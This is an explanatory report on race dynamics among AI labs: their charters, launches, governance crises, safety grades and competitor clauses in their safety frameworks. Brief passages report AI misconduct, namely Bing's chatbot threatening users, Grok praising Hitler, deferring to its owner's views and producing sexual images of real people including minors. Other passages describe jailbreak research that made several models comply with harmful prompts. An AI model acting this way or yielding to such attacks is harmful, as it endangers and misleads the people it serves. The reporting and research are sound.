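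OpenAI did get the resources it needed, through a subsidiary it created in March 2019 to take outside investment. The subsidiary capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and stayed under the control of the nonprofit's board. Google's advantage in money, chips and published papers did not keep it ahead. OpenAI's founders were right that Google was strong in 2015, but Musk, at least, greatly overestimated how hard Google would be to catch.

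Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing Altman and others of abandoning its original mission. He had invested $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the unanimous verdict and dismissed his claims, as DW reported. The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

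### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published a charter committing it to use any influence it obtains over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This restricts what OpenAI may do with a lead, but not how large the lead may be. The charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

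OpenAI's other, more unusual commitment is to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI will work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The 2013 model shows how a lab's promise to drop out and help the leader could reduce risk. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, with full enmity. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so its safety level is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90 percent. If the runner-up drops out, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent, even before counting any help it gives the leader. But if the third lab's capability is 0.79, the risk falls only to 89 percent. One lab's promise does little when another lab is close behind, so the promise would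 work much better if several labs made it.

The promise also depends on OpenAI's own judgement, since only OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how likely it is to succeed. A company that has spent billions on catching up has a strong reason to decide that a rival doesn't qualify. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Anthropic now leads the public rankings and presents itself as a safety-focused company, yet OpenAI still competes with it.

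OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, cited both the clause and the cap on investors' returns as safeguards against reckless racing. The company gave up the cap in a 2025 restructuring. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, does not include the promise to step aside. In it, Altman wrote that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", and that it expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation is a much weaker commitment than helping a rival win. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, and quoted a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that the solution was "for no one to have the ring".

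### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They registered it as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

Anthropic explained its strategy in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. It expected powerful AI to arrive soon whether or not Anthropic existed. It also expected some of the most serious safety problems to appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers would need such models to study those problems properly and find out which remedies work. Training large models is expensive, so a lab with this research plan also needs investors and customers. A lab at the frontier also has more influence over industry practice and government policy than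 one that only comments from outside.

One objection to founding Anthropic is that it added another competitor to the race. In the 2013 model with known capabilities, a new team does harm only if it is strong enough to narrow the leader's margin. Anthropic argues that its research requires it to be near the top, which would make it strong enough to do so. It could still reduce the overall risk if it took more care than the lab it displaced, despite facing the same pressure as its rivals, or if other labs adopted its safety methods.

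Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 but kept it for research. It released Claude only in March 2023, after OpenAI had released a similar product, and so gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. But in a pitch to investors that TechCrunch reported a month later, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Investors who believed this had a reason to fund a race. The prediction has not come true so far, since OpenAI and Google are both within a few points of Anthropic at the end of 2026.

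### ChatGPT and its rivals' schedules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. The underlying model was a modest advance on what OpenAI already sold to developers, but the chatbot reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. Google had a comparable system, LaMDA, but had been reluctant to release it, partly because it feared that false or offensive answers would damage its reputation. In December, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red".

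Over the next few months, the companies' launches came very close together:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 23 | Microsoft announces a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion |
| February 6 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| February 7 | Microsoft launches a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, using an OpenAI model |
| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
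| March 21 | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |
| April 20 | Google announces the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. Microsoft had less to lose than Google from releasing an unpredictable product, because its share of web search was small and Google's was dominant. The Bing chatbot's replies soon included threats to some users and a declaration of love to a journalist, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

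The timing is strong evidence that one release changed other companies' schedules, but weaker evidence that safety declined. The failures were embarrassing rather than dangerous, and Google might have launched a chatbot in 2023 anyway. Still, Google had held LaMDA back partly out of caution, and it changed course because of a competitor, not because it had solved the problems that worried it.

OpenAI knew that its launches could speed up the race between AI labs. According to GPT-4's safety documentation, the company asked expert forecasters what would make the model's release less likely to do so. They suggested waiting another six months and giving the launch less publicity. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model.

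### The pause letter and xAI

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter about what it called an "out-of-control race". The signatories, who included Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

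No major lab announced a pause. A limit at the level of GPT-4 would have restricted OpenAI immediately, while companies with weaker models could have kept developing them until they reached it. If the race had then resumed without new rules, OpenAI's lead would have been smaller and, according to the 2013 model, every lab would have had more reason to cut corners on safety. The proposal therefore depended on the shared rules being ready before the pause ended.

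According to OpenAI, Musk started a competing lab, xAI, in March 2023, the same month as the letter. He announced it in July, saying he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Altman had made the same argument to him about Google eight years earlier. Anyone who distrusts the existing labs can use this argument to justify starting another, which later founders may distrust in turn.

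### The argument for a responsible monopoly

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, September 2023) examines whether it would be better for one careful company to lead. Foundation models are large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses. The paper finds that the market for the best ones tends towards a *natural monopoly*, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

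The main reason is that training a model costs a great deal and running it costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent. A company that supplies 100 billion answers spends an average of two cents per answer, while one that supplies 10 billion spends eleven. Scarce chips, data and skilled researchers make entry harder still.

Vipra and Korinek argue that such concentration could help with safety. If race dynamics become severe, they argue, a monopoly held by a responsible AGI developer would be better than "breakneck competition" because society would have more time to understand and regulate the technology. Regulators would also have fewer companies to watch. The usual objection to monopolists, that they sell too little at too high a price, is also weaker if each sale harms third parties.

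Skeptics questioned how responsible the new labs would be. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they would put safety first, but they still had a profit motive, and investments from Microsoft and Google might weaken their commitment. Other companies would also keep competing. Meta was building its own models under a chief AI scientist who considered most safety concerns overblown, and it had published the parameters of its Llama model. Researchers used those parameters to develop attacks that also got around the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

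They also question whether a monopolist would go slowly. High profits and power over suppliers of chips and talent could let it build more capable models sooner than any company in a crowded market. It would have less reason to hurry without a rival to beat, but it could still gain by expanding into a market that might one day include most of the economy. A dominant company could also influence its regulators. And if most businesses depended on one model, an error or a successful attack could spread through the whole economy, and the supplier could ruin a customer by cutting off access.

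Vipra and Korinek recommend that governments keep the market open to new entrants, for example by blocking anticompetitive mergers, and hold the leading companies to high safety standards, much as they regulate public utilities. Breaking companies up would be a last resort. These policies partly conflict, since large companies can more easily afford heavy safety requirements. Vipra and Korinek acknowledge this but don't say how much concentration they would accept for a given gain in safety.

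The predicted monopoly has not appeared. In mid-2023, a paper by Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear market leader. Training costs have risen enormously since then, but several companies have found investors willing to fund them. If one lab does end up leading alone, the cause may be a takeoff in AI capability rather than the cost savings described in the paper.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

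The case for trusting one lab depends on whether anyone inside it can stop its leader. OpenAI had done more than most companies to make that possible. Its nonprofit board controlled the business and owed its duty to the mission, and only a minority of directors could have a financial stake. In November 2023, the board had six members, including Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

On November 17, four directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained to the board about Altman's honesty and management, and some staff were unhappy with how he handled safety and commercial pressure. One dispute was about racing between labs. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, had co-written a research paper that praised Anthropic for delaying Claude's release and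 avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. Altman had objected to her publishing it.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, including Sutskever, who had changed sides. Many employees also had money at stake, because the company was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

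During those days, the board also asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, but he declined. A merger, the remedy Armstrong and colleagues favoured, would have combined two of the strongest labs. But the board made the offer while it was losing control of OpenAI, and it could not have promised that OpenAI's staff would join the merged company.

A law firm that reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required his removal. The crisis is therefore not a clear example of a board stopping a dangerous project, but it does show that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if the staff and the main investor refuse to accept the decision.

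In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had expected that the threat to leave would weaken as OpenAI got closer to AGI. But in 2023 it was decisive, because Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ nearly all of OpenAI's staff. If OpenAI had been the only company able to do this work, they would have had nowhere comparable to go. So the existence of rivals can give employees power over a lab's leadership, but they may use it to defend a chief executive against the board that was supposed to restrain him. Sutskever and several other senior safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024.

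## Staff, rivals and graders name particular labs, 2024 and 2025

When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Jan Leike, who had run the company's Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week and said nearly the opposite. Over the next year and a half, employees, competitors and officials made serious complaints about each of the leading American labs and about DeepSeek. Most complaints were about alleged carelessness or bad faith, and only a few were about a lab's lead or influence.

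### Broken promises and secrecy at OpenAI

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. According to Fortune (2024), the team never received it. In a statement quoted by Silicon Republic, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members.

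Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* reports that Altman conceded Leike was right and said "we have a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman later promised rigorous testing, better security and more safety research, but did not address the complaint about computing power. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, which gave him a commercial reason to criticise OpenAI, but OpenAI's leaders did not dispute his account.

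Other safety researchers followed him, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

The complaint about secrecy began with OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, or they could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, said he had not known about the threat, and released former employees from the promise.

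A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They asked all the leading companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to allow open criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

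OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. But the committee consisted mostly of OpenAI directors, including Altman, and the signatories wanted a way to raise concerns with people outside the company.

### Late and missing safety reports at Google and xAI

A *model card* is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card until April 16, and the first version was only six pages long. In 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on each significant new model.

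Google said the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model internally, but within a week anyone with a free account could use it. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Publishing the test report late broke the spirit of Google's promise, but it doesn't mean the tests themselves were late or poor.

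xAI's record was worse. On July 8, 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, the social network that Musk also owns. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the next day, without a model card. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic admitted that his own company, OpenAI and Google had problems with their release practices too, but said they at least tested their models for danger and published the results.

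xAI apologised for the posts and blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, and it published a model card in August. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues add a more damaging detail. xAI's draft safety framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published a month after the model, no longer contained them.

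Users also found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion or the Middle East. xAI said it had not intended this and changed the model's instructions. If most people relied on one such model, its owner's opinions could influence a whole country's politics.

### Open release at Meta and DeepSeek

Once a company has published a model's parameters, it cannot withdraw them or stop users from removing the safeguards. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on one of Meta's older Llama models. Meta said that its terms forbade this use and that one outdated model mattered little compared with China's own investment in AI.

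In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg defended open release partly on the grounds that it would keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened.

DeepSeek's critics focused on how easily its R1 model, released in January 2025, complied with harmful requests. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models, using an automated method to get around their safeguards. R1 complied with all 50, but Llama 3.1 complied with 96 percent and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o with 86 percent, so keeping a model closed did not make it resistant to this attack. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26 percent.

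Dario Amodei said R1 had done worse than any other model in Anthropic's tests for information about biological weapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet. He was also campaigning for tighter controls on chip exports to China. In a *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek's researchers rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and recommended adding an external filter.

More recent evidence also favours closed models. A tracker described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) compares how models behave as autonomous agents, and the open-weight models did worst.

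### Regulatory capture and the charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had described his fear of the technology. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulators, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was exaggerating the dangers of AI to get state laws that would hurt smaller competitors.

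Anthropic had indeed supported SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei replied that Anthropic had backed SB 53 partly because it exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. This exemption addresses most of the complaint about startups. The rules would still burden a company just above the threshold more than they would burden Anthropic, but publishing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. Sacks also had an interest in the dispute, since the administration wanted to override state laws.

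In June, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said more bluntly that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this, and Amodei has supported safety rules for every lab, including his own. But his case for Anthropic being at the frontier depends on it being more careful than whoever would otherwise take its place.

### Which complaints concern concentration

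The complaints of 2024 and 2025 rest on six grounds, and they have different implications for whether one lab should lead.

| Ground | Example | Is it about concentration? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak practice | Grok 4's missing model card, R1's poor safeguards | No |
| Broken promises | OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, Google's late report | Only indirectly |
| Secrecy | OpenAI's exit agreements | Partly |
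| A leader's character | Distrust of Altman and Musk | Yes, if that person's lab leads |
| Commercial pressure | OpenAI's shortened tests | No, it is about rivalry |
| Lead or influence | Sacks and Huang on Anthropic | Yes |

Weak safeguards make a lab dangerous whatever its rank. Broken promises are more relevant to concentration because people who would accept a single leader have to trust what it says it will do with its lead. Secrecy also matters more as a lab gets further ahead. The signatories of the 2024 letter argued that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. If only one lab were at the frontier, outsiders could not compare its models with those of equally advanced rivals and would depend even more on its staff.

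According to Reuters, while raising $6.6 billion in October 2024, OpenAI asked investors not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. Altman later said the company had only warned investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took an active stake in a rival. Even on his account, OpenAI was making it harder for competitors to raise money. This was the clearest complaint about an attempt to increase concentration, but it got less attention than the others.

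### Two sets of grades

Two organisations have tried to compare the labs more systematically. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. It hopes that bad publicity will offset some of the competitive pressure to put profits before safety. In Askell and colleagues' terms, good grades could reduce the disadvantage a company faces if it takes care when its rivals do not.

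The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. They also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

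SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. Stelling and colleagues, who worked there, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores range from 0 percent, for a criterion the framework does not mention, to 100 percent, for one it could hardly meet better. Firm commitments ("we will") earn more points than tentative ones ("we may consider").

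| Lab | Index, Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | SaferAI, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− (0.88) | no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− (0.87) | no framework |
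| xAI | D− | D | D | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F (0.47) | no framework |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) | no framework |

The index's 2026 report also gives OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place, since its score of 2.28 is almost exactly on the grade boundary. SaferAI's other scores were 24 percent for the Emirati company G42, 18 each for Microsoft and Amazon, 16 for Nvidia, 11 for Magic, 10 for Naver and 8 for Cohere. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score just over 50 percent, about three times the median of 18.

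Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework and testing its models more. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It did not answer the questionnaire this time, and the graders found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A new indicator for serious incidents may also have contributed to its fall, because Grok had produced sexual images of real people, including minors.

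### What the grades measure

The grades reward disclosure, partly by design. The index's indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement that the institute organised against building superintelligence. Both indicators count only towards the information-sharing domain. Without that domain, the other five letter grades average 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta, so the top four stay in the same order.

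Disclosure makes more difference lower in the ranking. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, mostly because it publishes more about its tests, policies and plans. In current harms, the domain that depends most on how models behave, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C−, while Meta got a D−.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) shows how misleading published documents can be. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked 16 companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that they had kept their 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, compared with an average of 53. In 2024, its safety researchers were leaving and accusing it of neglecting safety. The score and the accusation could both be accurate, because Wang and colleagues gave a point for each practice a company documented, while Leike was describing how OpenAI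 set priorities internally. Companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting model parameters from theft, but some may have good reasons not to disclose their security measures.

SaferAI's scores have a similar weakness, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The scores measure what companies have written, so a company can score well with promises it doesn't keep. This is also why Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scores but trails it badly in the index. Meta's framework describes specific ways a disaster could happen, whereas Google's leaves more to the company's discretion. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so others can check them.

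The index's graders are well qualified, but several have taken public positions on these companies or on AI policy. Stuart Russell signed the 2023 pause letter and endorsed the 2024 employees' letter. Robert Trager co-wrote several of the race models of 2022 and 2023. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring in court. The graders' judgements also depend on what they value. They gave Anthropic credit for its work on AI legislation, while Sacks called much the same conduct regulatory capture. Most of the companies now seek military contracts, but the graders explicitly counted this against only Anthropic.

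Even Anthropic, in first place, earned only a C+, the highest overall grade in any edition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that the best grade in existential safety was a D in July 2025. A year later, it was only a D+. The graders called Anthropic's plan for controlling advanced AI "sensible but entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

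The three labs with the highest grades in 2026 are also the three most capable, in the same order. This fits the 2013 model's prediction that leaders take more care than the labs behind them, but it is weak evidence because these companies also face more public scrutiny and can afford more safety staff. The grades also don't show whether a larger lead would make Anthropic more careful, since none of the 37 indicators measures how far ahead a lab is. The institute lists concentration of power among the harms that its index does not capture well.

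### Whether rivals shortened the tests

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of competition shortening safety tests. OpenAI launched the model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives chose the date to draw attention away from Google and gave the safety staff nine days to test the model. Staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check the results. The Washington Post had earlier reported that the main tests took one week and that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

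OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. Some employees told the Journal that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than the company's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's August safety report rated the risk from persuasion as medium, low enough for release under its own rules. The evidence that Google's schedule affected the tests is fairly strong, though it comes from unnamed employees, and there is much weaker evidence that anyone was harmed as a result.

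In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing who said it had become less thorough. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a new reasoning model, while GPT-4's testers had six months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition in general rather than a particular rival's release. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain some of the time saved, but it might not find problems that take people months to notice.

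In other cases, a lab clearly changed its schedule because of a competitor, but there is no public evidence that its testing got worse. After DeepSeek released R1, Altman said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, after Google had released Gemini 3, he declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks.

For most of the other complaints, observers have only inferred that haste was the cause. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called Google's thin report on Gemini 2.5 Pro part of a "race to the bottom". Google never said competition had delayed the report, and no insider has publicly described shortened tests. xAI was catching up with larger labs when it released Grok 4, but it may have just cared less about safety reports. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders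 exit* (2024) linked the departures from OpenAI to its race to stay ahead, but Leike blamed the company's priorities and did not mention a competitor.

Labs can also resist the pressure to release quickly. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years because it needed more safety tests. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, the same day. OpenAI's model came out less than four weeks later, so the delay did the company little harm, but it shows that OpenAI does not always put speed first.

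Weak safety practice may also have causes other than competition. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed a lack of regulation in an interview with Fortune (2025). Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a legal analysis of how insurers might make AI companies more careful, lists several causes. Companies spend too little on safety because they are racing for market share and because competitors can benefit from their safety research without paying for it. Founders may also be overconfident, and companies could not pay for the worst disasters, a problem that Askell and colleagues had also raised. These last two problems would remain even if a lab had no rivals.

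## Safety rules that depend on what rivals do, 2023 to 2026

Several leading AI companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival has released a comparable system without those safeguards. They do this through *competitor clauses* in their *safety frameworks*, the published policies that set out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. In the race models, each team privately considers its rivals when it chooses a safety level, whereas a competitor clause puts part of that calculation in writing.

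### How a framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve frameworks by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

A company sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's parameters. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

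Risk can mean the total danger or the danger that one more model adds, which companies call *marginal risk*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a company can compare its model with a fixed point in the past or with whatever is available now. For biological weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. A rival's release cannot change either company's threshold, but it can change which safeguards a company thinks a model above the threshold needs.

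### The clauses at four labs

OpenAI added its clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company may lower its requirements if another developer has a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

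OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the clause's special conditions to this routine judgement, so OpenAI could give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without announcing it.

Google DeepMind uses only the routine kind of comparison. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) lets the company count a rival's similarly capable, poorly protected model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk of misuse. The company can also accept its own security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. A newsletter review by frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and noted that the framework still depends on internal judgement.

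Meta has moved away from comparisons with rivals. In its 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe would not happen without it, so Meta's model was unlikely to qualify once a competitor had released an equally dangerous one. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, announced in April 2026, a model is high-risk if its release could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, regardless of what others have released. The 2025 test is still one of two ways for a model to reach the critical level.

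| Lab and date | What a rival must have done | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Passed a capability threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | The clause names nobody | The overall risk from AI, including its own models |
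| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No fixed trigger | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and a trust if the comparison is a major reason to proceed | How rivals compare, how this affected the decision, the benefits of proceeding and its efforts to get regulation |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards | An "appropriate governance function" | Nothing specific to the comparison |
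| Meta, April 2026 | Made the same catastrophe possible, so that Meta's model is not unique | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Test results for comparable models and its reasons for release |

OpenAI sets the clearest conditions for relaxing safeguards. Anthropic's current policy requires the most explanation and the widest approval, while Google's wording gives the company the most freedom.

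### The case for matching a rival

If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict filters on OpenAI's model may prevent very little harm. The filters still cost money, delay releases and block some legitimate requests. OpenAI argues that a rival's release would raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it. Anthropic's 2024 clause was based on the similar reasoning that lowering its safeguards would add little risk.

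Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a broader argument, which also covers pausing development. It warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models, and with it some of its influence on policy. Anthropic gave the same argument in 2023 for being at the frontier at all. The argument assumes that rivals would not slow down when the careful lab does. Economists examined this assumption in their 2026 models.

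A conditional rule could also discourage recklessness. Askell and colleagues argue that a company is more likely to take care if it has less to gain by cheating a careful rival. If a lab knows its competitors will match any cut it makes to safeguards, it can expect a smaller advantage from making one. But the competitors would punish it by making their own models more dangerous to the public, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defends its clause as a deterrent.

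### Why the reasoning can fail

The most detailed criticism is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. It found that at least six of thirteen companies with frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to how much risk their models add beyond that from competitors' models. To justify lower safeguards, a company would have to know that a rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own to match would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

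Companies struggle to determine whether even their own models are dangerous enough to need stricter protections. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's model is harder, because the rival may publish results from different tests or exaggerate what its model can do. Its safeguards are also hard to judge, because companies keep some of them confidential. A company under pressure to release quickly may be too ready to believe that its competitor is careless. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which could help, but companies don't explain in their safety frameworks how they would make such comparisons.

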